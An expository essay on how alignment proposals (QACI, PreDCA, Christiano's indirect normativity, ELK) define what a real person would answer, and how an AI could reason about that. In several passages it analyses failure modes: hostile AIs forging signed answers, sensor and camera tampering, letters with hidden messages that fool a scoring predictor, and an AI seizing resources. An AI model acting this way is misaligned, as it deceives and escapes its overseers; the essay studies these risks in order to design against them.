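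If Anna would almost certainly fall asleep over a message, the formula leaves out that outcome and rescales the probabilities of the rare worlds where a signed answer exists. She then appears to have a firm opinion, when she would most likely have given no answer. Her computer could prevent this by signing an empty file automatically at the deadline.

The hash function must also be hard to compute. Otherwise, a program f could find the word "no" anywhere, compute its signature and present the result as a signed reply. Leake and Persson therefore require the hash to take more time to compute than the correct locating programs have. The AI must also be unable to compute it, even with "superintelligently clever tricks", although people can. Their example is a hash that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to an ordinary one. Nobody has proved that a function with these properties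 exists.

Leake and Persson use H in a larger plan, in which the first hypothetical message asks the person for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The person answers with a formula, which may itself depend on the same person's answers to further messages in the same week. The person can therefore work on the problem over long chains of hypothetical weeks, and the AI tries to choose the action that would score highest. The chains idealise the person's judgement much as the terminal does in Christiano's 2012 goal, and we can again drop them and keep H.

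### Garbage and forgeries

*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the proposal, predicts that a program which finds the file in one world will return "garbage" in the immense majority of other worlds. The hope was that working programs would still outweigh the noise. The later requirement that f find every replacement file rules out the crudest failures, but g can still scramble other parts of the world.

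Much of this garbage seems fairly harmless. If a replacement scrambles Anna's brain, she won't produce a signed answer, and the hypothesis is eliminated. If she does produce one, the shared past favours versions of Anna that could have existed that morning, such as the one whose neighbour dropped in. H then averages over several possible Annas instead of describing one exact snapshot. But nobody has shown that these programs carry more weight than the rest, and Leake also only hopes that the good signal will outweigh the noise.

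Deliberate forgeries are more dangerous. *QACI* describes an AI that fills nearly all the space it can reach with fake questions and answers, each as easy to find as possible. The main defence is to consider only intervals before the AI first appears. For each pair f and g, the formal version also considers only the states nearest in time where the pair works.

But this rule compares states separately for each pair. A forger can mark its fakes so that a special program finds only them, and then the nearest state for that program is a fake. The remaining protection is that later states have less weight. A century is about 877,000 hours, so a signed forgery that appears a century after the message has about 1/2^40 of the weight of a reply after one hour. Other things being equal, the forgery still outweighs Anna's reply if the program that finds it is more than 40 bits shorter than the one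 that finds her reply.

The forger could also be somewhere other than Earth. In a many-worlds universe, a random generator anywhere produces every possible file in some branch, so q is no longer strictly unique. Leake asks whether alien AIs could use this to forge any file, and leaves the question to someone who knows more physics. Her provisional defence is to use Rose, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats, to combine the scores that different hypotheses recommend. This might protect the AI's choice of action, but it doesn't remove a false answer from H.

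The signed answer may also come from a hostile AI instead of Anna, if the new message leads somebody to launch one during the hypothetical week. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem. An ordinary accident, such as a lorry hitting Anna, matters less to the full plan because it can ask many hypothetical copies of her, and the others can notice if one is hit.

Anna's reaction is perhaps the biggest problem for an unidealised H. In QACI, she expects a file of random bits to contain gibberish but finds a sensible question, so she is in the same position as Christiano's person with the 100,000 coins. She would conclude almost at once that she is hypothetical. Leake considers whether this might drive someone mad, and replies that a person who understands the situation well would go on cooperating. That may be true of a volunteer who helped to design the scheme, but even the volunteer might answer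 the same question differently if it came in an ordinary e-mail.

One reader objected that the plan as a whole constrains the AI so heavily that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked at all. The reader would prefer a system whose abilities people can increase gradually. This objection applies to the goal and not to H.

Leake doesn't claim that the mathematics is finished. It doesn't yet specify which hash function to use, how to combine the scores, or how to make sure that the files pick out our world. Little public work since 2023 seems to fill these gaps.

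### Looking for an agent instead of an answer

Leake took two ideas from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy: locating the user in a model of the whole world, and using the user as they were before the AI existed. Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), looks for a person's utility function instead of their answers.

For each hypothesis about the world, the AI first looks for its own *precursors*, the agents that could have acted so that its code never ran. For example, a person who could have refused to press the start button is a precursor. The AI then sorts the precursors into humans, irrelevant agents and hostile ones, and discards any hypothesis that contains a hostile precursor, since it probably describes a simulation built to deceive the AI. Finally, it works out the humans' utility functions and pursues a combination of them.

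PreDCA treats Anna's behaviour as evidence about what she wants. When she writes "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, a good inference would presumably treat this as a failed attempt to name the right city. Fitting utility functions to people in this way idealises them, so PreDCA doesn't define an unidealised H, although it locates the person in a similar way.

PreDCA also needs a mathematical theory of what an agent is and what it wants, while QACI only has to recognise strings of bits. Leake chose strings partly because information theory offers guarantees about them. PreDCA's advantage is that nobody has to answer a strange file, so it doesn't depend on how people react when they suspect they are hypothetical.

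Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, argues that the method for finding out which programs are running actually detects which results the universe contains information about. Suppose a computer is running a program that searches for a contradiction in a formal theory. A second program, which no computer is running, would search for a model that proves the theory consistent. They can't both succeed, so if we imagine a different result for the second program, the result of the first has to change too, and so does the physical world. The method therefore counts the second program as running. If Soto is right, the method might also detect a person whom somebody had only predicted very accurately.

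Soto also doubts that the AI could sort the precursors reliably. Hostile simulators can make themselves resemble humans, so a model of human thinking would have to be very precise to exclude them. His main worry is that the AI has to search a huge space of hypotheses and can remove the dangerous ones only by approximate methods. Much the same objection applies to the search for f and g in QACI. Kosoy hopes to answer the objection by proving a theorem that, under suitable assumptions, the AI would converge on hypotheses compatible with the user's own beliefs. This would rule out any hypothesis in which somebody else is the user.

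## Reasoning about the function without computing it

None of these definitions gives an AI a practical way to calculate what Anna would say. Nobody can compute the mixture of programs even in principle, nobody can yet build the emulation, and QACI requires a sum over entire worlds. Soon after Christiano published his 2012 goal, *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objected that it was really about safely outsourcing the work to a group of human uploads (emulated people). A reader of Christiano's post raised much the same objection, and added that such a roundabout plan makes sense only for someone with very little time but enormous computing power. Another reader replied that the AI could start on weak hardware. A goal of the form "do what program X would output" requires the AI to reason about X's likely output, which it can do without running X.

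### The argument of 2012

Christiano's case for this runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can pursue a goal that refers to a program's output without running the program.
2. People can form sound beliefs about what H returns, although none of them can compute it.
3. An AI that reasons at least as well as people do can form the same beliefs. Failing that, it can notice that people are good at predicting one another, and then watch them or ask them.

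If all this is right, an AI can act sensibly on a goal defined through H from the day somebody switches it on.

The least controversial part of the argument is that an AI needn't run the program. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if n, the number of primes below 2^(2^100), ends in a 7. Nobody will ever compute n, but there are ten possible last digits and no known reason to favour any of them, so the ticket is worth buying at £5 but not at £20. The argument requires only that the AI assign reasonable probabilities in this way. One reader took Christiano to mean that the AI would prove theorems about its goal and take only provably good actions, but that is a far stronger requirement, and a hopeless one, since nobody can prove that Anna disapproves of torture.

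People seem to have reasonable beliefs about H, but Christiano added the condition that the definition must work for the reasons people think it does. We expect H to return "no" when a message asks Anna to approve of torture because we assume the definition picks out a model of Anna. If the shortest program that fits her record instead computes a universe and ignores the message, our confidence is misplaced, and an AI that copied our reasoning would make the same mistake.

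The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an AI can form the same beliefs. Christiano described this as a low bar, because the AI only has to realise basically what is going on in the definition. Whether it can do so depends on how it handles uncertainty about mathematics.

### Probabilities over a fixed number

Let x be a message that asks Anna whether the police should torture a suspect, and let h = H("no" | x). Once we have chosen a definition of H, h is a fixed number between 0 and 1, just as n is a fixed whole number. The AI doesn't know h, so it spreads probability over the values h might have. If it gives 80% to h = 0.95 and 20% to h = 0.30, its own probability that Anna says no is

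0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

This sum contains two kinds of probability. The 0.95 reflects accidents such as the ringing telephone, and further thought cannot raise it to 1. The 80% is there because nobody has done the calculation, and an AI with enough computing power could do it and be certain of the answer.

A critic objected that exact predictions of a long deliberation may be infeasible, and that nobody can say what counts as a valid approximate prediction without first specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano agreed that exact predictions may be infeasible but denied that the AI needs them. He wanted a system that picks the action with the highest expected score, given its uncertainty about what the deliberation would return. Such a system never has to act as if a single prediction were true.

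The difference can be large. Suppose the AI's goal is the score that Anna would give to a plan for the high street, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. It is sure that she would give a modest plan 50. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would give an ambitious plan 70, and a 40% chance that she would give it −1,000 because it blocks the only route for ambulances. An AI that acts on its best guess picks the ambitious plan, since 70 is more than 50. An AI that maximises the expected score picks the modest plan, since the ambitious plan's expected score is 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −358.

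The second machine also has a reason to find out more. If it could give up one point to learn Anna's verdict on the ambitious plan, it would ask rather than guess, because it could then choose the better plan in either case, for an expected score of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 − 1 = 61. *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, uses the same structure to predict that the AI will behave sensibly before it knows what a person's reflection would conclude.

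### Logical induction

The AI can't get its probabilities from textbook probability theory, which requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Under that rule, every theorem has a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove, so a reasoner that obeyed it would already know whether n is odd. Real reasoners need probabilities that make sense before they finish the calculation.

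The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a computable algorithm that does this. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including claims about the outputs of long-running computations, and refines the probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea through a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The price on day n is the reasoner's probability on that day, and anyone may buy from the reasoner or sell to it at that price. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, very roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy earns unlimited profits while keeping its possible losses within a fixed limit. "Polynomial-time" means that the number of steps a computer needs to run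 the strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose each day brings a new statement of the form "this long calculation ends in a 7", and a theorem prover settles each statement years later. A market sells shares that pay $1 if the statement is true. If one in ten statements turns out to be true but the market keeps charging 30 cents, a trader who sells these shares gains an average of 20 cents on each. The trader has to wait for some bets to settle before making more, but the profits still grow without limit. Simple strategies can't exploit a logical inductor's prices forever, so the price must settle near 10 cents, even though nobody programmed that figure into the market.

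*Logical Induction* lists this ability to find the right statistical summary for statements that look random among the algorithm's main properties. The algorithm also learns patterns of truth and falsehood that can be written down in polynomial time, often long before it could check the individual statements. It learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. According to the paper, it also comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning.

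As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, the framework values shares by considering all the ways of assigning "true" and "false" that respect the basic rules of logic. If it paid out only when somebody proved a statement, its prices would measure provability instead. A share in "n is odd" and a share in "n is not odd" are together worth $1 in every such assignment. If the pair cost 90 cents, a trader could gain 10 cents on each pair, even if neither statement were ever proved. This pushes the two probabilities towards a total of 1, and statements that nobody can prove may still have sensible prices. That is useful for H because a computer can only approach the weights in the universal prior from below, so a statement such as "H gives 'no' more than 90%" may have neither a proof nor a disproof.

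This shows that probabilities over mathematical facts can be legitimate, but not that a logical inductor would predict Anna's answers well. The guarantees concern the long run and don't specify when the probability of a particular statement will become reasonable. Christiano similarly accepted the guarantees of a related class of predictors in the limit, but thought they had no force in the cases that matter. Traders also learn from statements that the theorem prover eventually settles, and it will probably never settle what Anna would have written about four hundred pages of traffic statistics. A trader that makes money on short calculations may also bet on H, but its earlier success doesn't guarantee that it will predict H well.

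The largest gap is that the logical induction criterion doesn't specify how strongly an observation of the physical world should count as evidence about a function defined by programs and weights. This market's news comes from a theorem prover, so it doesn't include Anna's e-mails. We could add statements such as "Anna wrote 'no' on Monday" to the news, but logic alone doesn't connect that statement with the function's value.

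### The hash objection

One reader of the 2012 post used this gap to raise an objection. Christiano's definition contains recordings of a person's brain. The reader imagined replacing them with their cryptographic hash, the kind of random-looking string that signs Anna's replies in QACI, and adding an instruction to search all possible recordings for the one with this hash, then continue as before.

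The hash has to be long enough to identify the recordings. If the recordings take N bits and the hash has k bits, about 2^(N−k) files of that length share any given hash, so a short hash doesn't determine which file it came from. With k = 2N, the expected number of other files that share the hash is only about 2^(−N). The new definition then almost certainly specifies the same function as the old one, although computing its answers requires an extremely long search.

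People who knew about the replacement would be as confident as before that H returns "no" to torture, because they remember whose brain it was. An AI that has only the definition has just a search procedure and a long string of meaningless bits to work with. If somebody secretly swapped Anna's hash for the hash of a sadist's brain recordings, an AI that couldn't break the hash would have to give the same probabilities in both cases, because it couldn't tell the two definitions apart. Better mathematics wouldn't help unless it was good enough to break the hash. The reader concluded that we can't safely assume that the AI "can carry out any reasoning that we can carry out".

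Unlike the AI, people know where the string came from. They treat the origin of the data as evidence about a mathematical fact, which is the step missing from the 2012 argument.

People often use observations of the physical world to revise their beliefs about mathematical facts, and this is legitimate. Suppose a bank publishes a 600-digit number. About half a percent of numbers that size are the product of exactly two primes, so that is a sensible starting probability that this one is. If an engineer at the bank then explains that her program made the number by multiplying two large primes, the probability rises to nearly 100%, even though nobody has factorised the number and its factors were fixed all along.

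An AI could reason about Anna's hash in the same way if it knew that a laboratory had recorded her brain, that the laboratory's computer had turned the recordings into this particular string, and that a model recovered from the recordings would answer as the living Anna does. All of this is knowledge about the world outside the definition. (Christiano later changed the definition instead, by stating it in the AI's own concepts.)

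### A worked case

Suppose the AI is 90% confident that the definition picks out Anna. If it does, the AI gives a 95% probability to her saying no to torture. If the definition picks out something else, the AI has no idea what it would return, and gives "no" 50%. Then

P(no) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

The AI can raise its estimate from 90.5% to at most 95% by studying Anna, because even if it became certain that she would say no, the total would be 0.9 + 0.05. To get beyond that, it has to study the definition's history, for example by reading the laboratory's records. If it knew nothing about the history, the 90% would shrink to almost nothing and its estimate would be close to 50%, however well it knew Anna. In the hash version, knowing Anna well would not improve the estimate.

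The remaining 10% does little harm as long as the AI has no reason to expect one answer over the other, because the possible answers cancel out and Anna's answer decides the result. This fails once the AI has a theory about what else the definition might have picked out. If it suspects simulators who want the answer "yes", the 50% becomes 0% and the total falls to 85.5%. The problem is worse with scores. If something other than Anna could award a score a thousand times larger than any she would give, a 10% chance of it could outweigh everything the AI knows about her. A goal defined through H should therefore limit the scores.

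### Would asking help?

The simplest reply to the hash objection is that nobody would use a hash. Christiano's definition includes the full recordings, so the AI can study them. The reader who raised the objection admitted having no strong argument that an AI couldn't work out a usable model of a person from such recordings. Doing so only seemed implausible to that reader if the AI started with roughly the computing power needed to emulate a brain, to within a couple of orders of magnitude.

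The strength of the hash objection depends a good deal on the record used to define the function. Raw, unlabeled signals from 86 billion nerve cells might be nearly as opaque as a hash. The objection is much weaker if the record consists of the messages Anna read and her replies, because these are in English and any reader can see what sort of person wrote the replies. The AI would still have to expect that the simplest programs that fit this record behave like Anna.

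Christiano had also allowed for an AI that couldn't do this reasoning by itself. It would only have to recognise that people have powerful models of other people, and it could then use those models by imitating human reasoning or "by simply asking". The critic couldn't see what the AI would learn by asking, or even what it would ask and how anyone could answer, since nobody knows how to define torture formally.

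That part of the criticism seems to demand too much. H takes messages in ordinary language, so the AI can ask Anna's sister in ordinary language too, and she doesn't need a formal definition of torture to know what Anna thinks of it. But her answer is evidence about Anna, and only an AI that already connects Anna to H can treat it as evidence about H. In the worked case, asking the sister can raise the 95% but doesn't change the 90%. The AI would do better to ask the engineers where the string in its definition came from. Their answer is testimony about a physical event, like the explanation from the bank, and the AI has to be built so that testimony can change its mathematical beliefs.

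### Must the AI assume a universal prior?

Christiano found it sketchy for an AI to observe the world and draw mathematical conclusions from the assumption that its environment is sampled from the universal prior.

A string of 2,000 random-looking bits might appear both in the AI's definition and on the laboratory's computers. If the laboratory's computer produced the string and an engineer copied it into the definition, a program for that world needs to account for those bits only once. If the match were a coincidence, the program would have to account for them twice and would be about 2,000 bits longer. The universal prior therefore practically rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary mix-up. If one set of recordings in a hundred has the wrong name on it, the AI should be at most 99% sure that this one is Anna's.

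An AI needs an assumption like this to learn enough about its surroundings to build a power station. Christiano wasn't sure, though, that an AI with such a complicated goal should or would make it. He thought that if it did, it could probably also reason about where its goal had come from. A further danger then is that an AI that takes the universal prior seriously might decide that it is living in a simulation, as in the malign-prior argument, and that the simulator has perverse motives. The laboratory's records would then be part of the simulation, and the AI should draw very different conclusions from them.

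Christiano expected a properly formulated *updateless decision theory* to avoid these problems. In such a theory, an agent chooses the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might observe, instead of revising its beliefs after each observation and then choosing. He added that if the theory didn't avoid the problems, people would have to deal with them anyway. His expectation may be right, but nobody had finished developing such a theory.

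The inference from origin to content doesn't strictly depend on the universal prior. People believed engineers long before Solomonoff defined it. The AI needs some prior under which records of a string's origin are usually correct and computers usually compute what their makers intended. The universal prior is one candidate. It has an exact definition, but it carries the risk of hostile simulators and requires an arbitrary choice of programming language.

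Another reader suggested that the AI might ask the hypothetical person which prior to use. This is circular as it stands, because the AI needs a prior to form any belief about what the person would reply. The reader accepted that the idea wouldn't work without some kind of bootstrapping. Somebody pointed out in response that it isn't clear what the probabilities should be *about*, and that the AI's starting principles should at least allow fundamental corrections later. People manage by starting with a rough prior and correcting it, but an AI with a bad enough starting prior would misread the corrections too.

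### Pursuing a goal that nobody can score

A separate objection is that even if the AI can form beliefs about H, nobody knows how to build a system that acts on them. In a later exchange with Christiano, a critic argued from the theory of computation that building an agent for an arbitrary goal may be infeasible. Every function has a best possible efficient predictor, but in general that predictor needs built-in information that takes as much computation to produce as the function itself. For H, somebody would have to do the impossible calculation before building the AI.

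The critic saw better prospects for functions whose questions and answers are easy to produce *together*. Factorising a 600-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone can multiply two primes and get a problem along with its solution. A computer can generate millions of such pairs to train a predictor. No similar method produces a message together with the reply H assigns to it.

Christiano answered that people already pursue abstractly defined goals. The critic replied that they can do so only for very special ones, since their intuitions about mathematics come from statements with short proofs or refutations. Christiano then described an elaborate process of reflection, far too complex to simulate and probably with no short proofs that reveal much about its result. He argued that someone could still try to maximise that result, and that this was good enough. His example is convincing, at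 least for H. Anna's sister has never proved anything about Anna, but she would do rather well if somebody paid her to organise a party that Anna would have liked.

But the fact that people can do this doesn't show how to *train* a machine to do it, and Christiano conceded that no technique known at the time could. Training for simple goals is easier because a computer can calculate the score and use it as feedback. For H, the only available score comes from a predictor, which may give poor feedback even if it reports its best estimates and is as accurate as possible. Suppose Anna would object to any letter with a secret message hidden in its wording. A machine can learn to write letters whose hidden messages no efficient program can detect. The predictor gives those letters the same score as letters without hidden messages, although Anna would give them zero if she knew how they were written.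 Christiano thought the approach should be "at best plan B" behind methods with more direct feedback.

### Would the AI use up the world to find out?

The reader who said that the AI needn't run program X was told that it might need to in practice, though not in principle, and that if the calculation required all the matter in the universe, the AI might take it. Somebody else added that the AI might find human brains convenient for the calculation.

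Christiano's distinction answers part of this. An AI that had to *predict* H exactly would always need more computing power, and under the definition by simplest programs it would never finish. An AI that maximises an expected score will run a calculation only if the result might change its choice and raise the score by more than running the calculation lowers it. In the high-street example, the modest plan scores 50 and perfect knowledge of Anna's views would raise the expected score to 62, so knowing H exactly is worth only 12 points.

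Whether the AI would dismantle the Earth to gain 12 points depends on what it already believes. Suppose it could learn Anna's verdict by turning the Earth into computer parts, and that she would score doing so at either −1,000 or 1,000. If the AI is 90.5% confident that she would object, the expected loss is 0.905 × 1,000 − 0.095 × 1,000 = 810 points, so it leaves the Earth alone. If it has no idea what she would think, it treats both scores as equally likely and the expected loss is zero, so it dismantles the Earth for the 12 points.

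The danger is thus greatest at the beginning, when the AI knows least about H. Several readers worried about this phase because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that doesn't yet know its goal has a reason to collect them and no moral guidance in the meantime. If the goal is too complicated ever to become clear, the AI might stay in this phase permanently. Another participant was less worried, arguing that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant thought it more likely that, with realistic computers, the AI would never manage to do anything at all.

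The optimistic view assumes that the AI learns about people at least as fast as it learns about engineering, which the definition doesn't ensure. An AI could design an excellent mine from a physics textbook before it could make sense of Anna's recordings. Its builders can help it learn about her sooner by first giving it evidence that takes little computation to interpret: where the recordings came from, who Anna is, and a few thousand of her letters. They can also keep H small. Emulating one brain for an hour is a large but finite calculation, whereas the person at Christiano's terminal may run programs of any length for as long as they like, so an AI that tried to follow them would always have more to compute.

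## Stating the function in the AI's own concepts

An AI that has read a few thousand of Anna's letters will already have some way of predicting her replies, whether or not anybody has defined H for it. Instead of writing H as a program, we can point to whatever the AI uses for those predictions. Let M be the AI's model of the world, and suppose we have found the variables in M that stand for the message on Anna's screen (X), her state at nine o'clock (S) and her reply (R). Then

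H(a | x, s, e) = P_M(R = a | do(X = x), S = s),

where P_M is the probability that M gives. This is the earlier formula for an intervention, except that M now supplies the function g.

Pointing avoids most of the hash objection, because the definition no longer contains a string that the AI has to decode. Anything the AI learns about Anna changes its estimate of H directly. The designers may not have found the right variables in M, but they can investigate that by e-mailing Anna and comparing her reply with the prediction.

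The drawbacks are that nobody can write the definition down before the AI exists and that M will contain errors. We can let R refer to the reply itself so that those errors don't become correct by definition, as they could with the emulation. The formula then gives only the AI's current estimate of H, and the AI has a reason to improve M.

### Translating between two models

An AI's model of the world needn't use the same concepts as a person's. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding which parts of the AI's model correspond to the things people talk about, so that the AI can use a goal people state in their own terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond. A person's model might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The AI's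 model might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A short program can translate between the two by checking each point for the diamond.

Other mismatches would be harder to bridge. An AI might predict the distant future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues remark that such an AI should still predict well what individual people say, which is a good reason to expect H to be easier to find than most things people care about. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables match no concept a person would recognise, and they note that researchers already find a good deal inside large language models that they can't interpret.

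Anna's welfare is harder to find in M than H is. M may contain her blood pressure, her bank balance and the number of times she laughs in a week, but none of these is her welfare, and no instrument measures it. If we asked people to score her welfare in many situations and then searched M for a quantity that matches the scores, the best match would be what those people would say about her welfare, including their mistakes. This problem doesn't arise for H, because H is what a person would say.

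Anna's replies also arrive as strings of characters, so designers can compare each one with a prediction made beforehand. If the right variable gives each of her actual replies a probability of 90% and a wrong one gives each 50%, twenty replies favour the right variable by about 127,000 to one. A variable for "text sent from Anna's address" would pass this test for a while, but it would stop matching "text that Anna writes" as soon as her grandson answered an e-mail from her account.

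These checks cover only messages that somebody sends. M may also have learned the habits of the people who write to Anna, and could then return the equivalent of the doctor's 69%. Sending her some randomly chosen messages would expose that error, but it would not expose errors about messages too strange for anyone to include.

### Two ways of answering a question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about a different problem, in which a machine guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. One component, the predictor, takes the video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and choose the plan whose video looks best. But some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos still look fine.

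The predictor got the video right, so its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering. The designers train a second component, the *reporter*, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that correspond to the diamond and answers from those. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two agree in every case where the person isn't fooled.

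One of the report's examples shows how far apart they can be. A plan includes reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. The AI knows that this often corrupts the camera, so it gives tampering a probability of 49%. A person notices the memory accesses, thinks nothing of them, and gives tampering 1%. Both give a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. Then the video shows the diamond in its place, which happens only if somebody tampered with the camera or the vault stopped the robber. Treating the two events as independent, the probability of tampering is

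direct translator: 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01 − 0.0049) ≈ 99%

human simulator: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001) ≈ 50%.

If Anna watched this video, H should favour answers such as "I can't tell", regardless of what information the AI has about computer memory. Christiano and colleagues treat the human simulator as a failure to prevent, but someone who wants an unidealised response function would keep that component.

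Several difficulties in training a direct translator become advantages when the target is H. A single mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake and the direct translator doesn't. The report therefore considers how trainers might keep the error rate as low as one in a billion. For H, a label that records what Anna wrote can't be wrong in this way, even if she wrote "Sydney". The simulator has an advantage in simplicity, because its size depends only on how complicated the person's own model is, while the direct translator may become more complicated as the AI's model grows. The simulator also keeps working when designers change the rest of the predictor, as long as the new version represents videos in the same way.

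However, some human simulators are idealised. The report considers having one person operate the vault and try to fool another who is watching. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a simulator of the observer gets this case wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right, but its answers are those of someone more thorough than either person. For an unidealised H, the labels have to come from Anna herself, working to her usual deadline. Asking her to review her answers would idealise her, although it is a sensible way to clean up most data.

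The original problem can also return through the labels. If Anna's sister supplies them by guessing what Anna would write, the reporter learns the sister's opinion of Anna. If they come from the mail server, the reporter may learn to predict what the server will record. The server, like the camera in the vault, can be tampered with, and its record would then differ from what Anna writes.

Having H also doesn't solve the problem of the vault. A machine that scores its plans by what Anna would say after watching the predicted video still has an incentive to fake the video. Using her answers to judge outcomes requires some other way to ensure that what she sees is accurate.

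In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, some entrants tried to recognise a human simulator by its similarity to another program that predicts human behaviour. The counterexample was a simulator whose workings had been scrambled so that nobody could adapt it to any other task. The scrambled simulator would still be enough for somebody who wants H, since they only need a black box that returns Anna's answers. But they couldn't look inside it to check whether it would still give Anna's answers to messages unlike the ones they had tested.

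### A goal built from future people's answers

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses both kinds of reporter to define a goal. It assumes somebody has solved the vault problem, so the AI truthfully answers plain questions about what would happen. Anna still can't judge what an action will do over a century, but she can compare two versions of herself a day from now. She would probably rather leave her decisions to a version that has eaten than to one that has missed a meal.

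The AI considers many possible worlds, and today's Anna picks the person in them she would most like to delegate to. This will usually be a version of herself tomorrow, but it could be someone wiser, or someone else entirely if she is about to die. That person picks another delegate from the same possible worlds, and so on for a long time. The AI can't question people who don't exist yet, so it predicts their choices. It then takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

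At each step, the AI needs a prediction of what somebody would say, which the human simulator provides, and a truthful account of whether the people on camera are alive and fed, which the direct translator provides. Each choice is an unidealised answer. The idealisation comes from the length of the chain, much as it came from the terminal in Christiano's 2012 goal.

The AI has to keep people safe, acquire resources on their behalf, and let them decide later how to use those resources. It can do this without predicting the last delegate's opinions in any detail. Christiano and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would have to reason about how to gain long-term influence, so an equally capable friendly one could do the same. The friendly AI would also need only a basic understanding of people, such as that they will be unhappy if they end up powerless. The argument assumes that people are content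 to wait while they work out what they want, and that keeping them safe in the meantime doesn't take too much of the AI's resources.

Small errors can accumulate along the chain. If each daily choice had a one in 10,000 chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of getting through thirty years without such an error would be only about one in three. The report replies that people already live this way, since what Anna does today affects who she is tomorrow, with or without an AI. This is a fair point, but it gives no assurance that the chain ends well.

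Manipulation is another danger. Suppose Anna watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer and decides, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. No single step looks wrong to her. The report's tentative remedy is to compare many possible futures that look equally good to her today. If in nearly all of them she watches a different advertisement and has no interest in paperclips, the AI should discount the one in which she devotes her life to them. But averaging over possible futures can also mislead. If most possible mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, the average future person would be mad, so the AI must also favor conditions like those people have always lived in.

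### Wei Dai's objections

When Wei Dai asked what the new definition improved on, Christiano answered that his main concern with the 2012 version was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the hypothetical people in the 2012 version were very unlike real people and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

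The 2021 version requires only predictions that should be easy for a capable AI, about people who live in the real world under its protection. The AI no longer has to connect a mathematical fact with the physical world, the step on which the hash objection depended. Christiano added that, ideally, nobody in the chain could distinguish their situation from a real person's, so none of them would conclude that they existed only to help define a utility function.

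Wei Dai doubted that the predictions would all be easy. A chain of delegates could lead to someone in a world that the AI considers very improbable. An AI that seeks power mainly needs to predict the futures it expects, so it may not be able to predict people in a strange one. Christiano replied that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who would actually exist. He shared the worry about alien people, who would be hard to reason about and might behave oddly. That restriction seems right, but the rule for choosing delegates has to include it, since Anna's favourite future might well be an unlikely one.

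Wei Dai's second objection was about the last delegate in the chain, who is busy with their own life. The AI still needs a way to get their opinion about what it should do today. The obvious method is to copy them, put the copy in a virtual room and explain the situation. But the copy then knows that it isn't living in the real world, which brings back the problem of a person who notices the hypothetical.

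Christiano hoped to avoid asking that question. Each person would say only what they wanted for their own future, as though giving their AI its next instructions. Suppose a future Anna asks for a hospital, and the AI in her world can't build one because it failed to gather the resources years before. Today's AI notes the failure and chooses a different course. Future Anna evaluated only her own prospects and had no reason to suspect that her answer would affect the past.

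He conceded that the strong form of this probably wouldn't work. Future Anna may become wise enough to see a mistake in her past. If she reports it, the AI will steer towards another future and she will never exist, so she has a motive to keep quiet. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it. If everyone reported being satisfied with the world they were in, the AI would have no reason to acquire resources for them. Christiano had separated the people who judge a world from the people who live in it so that the AI couldn't gain by manipulating the inhabitants. He saw no way to restore the AI's incentive without giving up that separation.

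The definition also relies on counterfactuals. The AI has to work out, for example, what Anna would say next week if it locked the door today. Christiano and colleagues think this may be a reasonable demand only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such cases at least implicitly. The demand is smaller for H alone, because the snapshot is fixed and only the message changes. But a message that nobody would send also puts Anna in an improbable world, so Wei Dai's first objection applies to much of H's table.

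### Do language models keep speakers apart?

Pointing to the AI's idea of Anna's opinion works only if the AI represents her opinion separately from what it treats as true. Researchers have begun to look for this separation in language models, usually with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes as input a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

For *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters change the state of two objects, sometimes without seeing what the other does. When a question asks what one of the characters believes, the model uses internal labels to look back through the story and retrieve the right state. If one character can see the other, a further lookup updates the first character's belief. Similarly, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025)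 reports that, in a model that processes video, probes on many of the attention heads (the components that move information between positions) could recover a protagonist's belief in a simple grid world.

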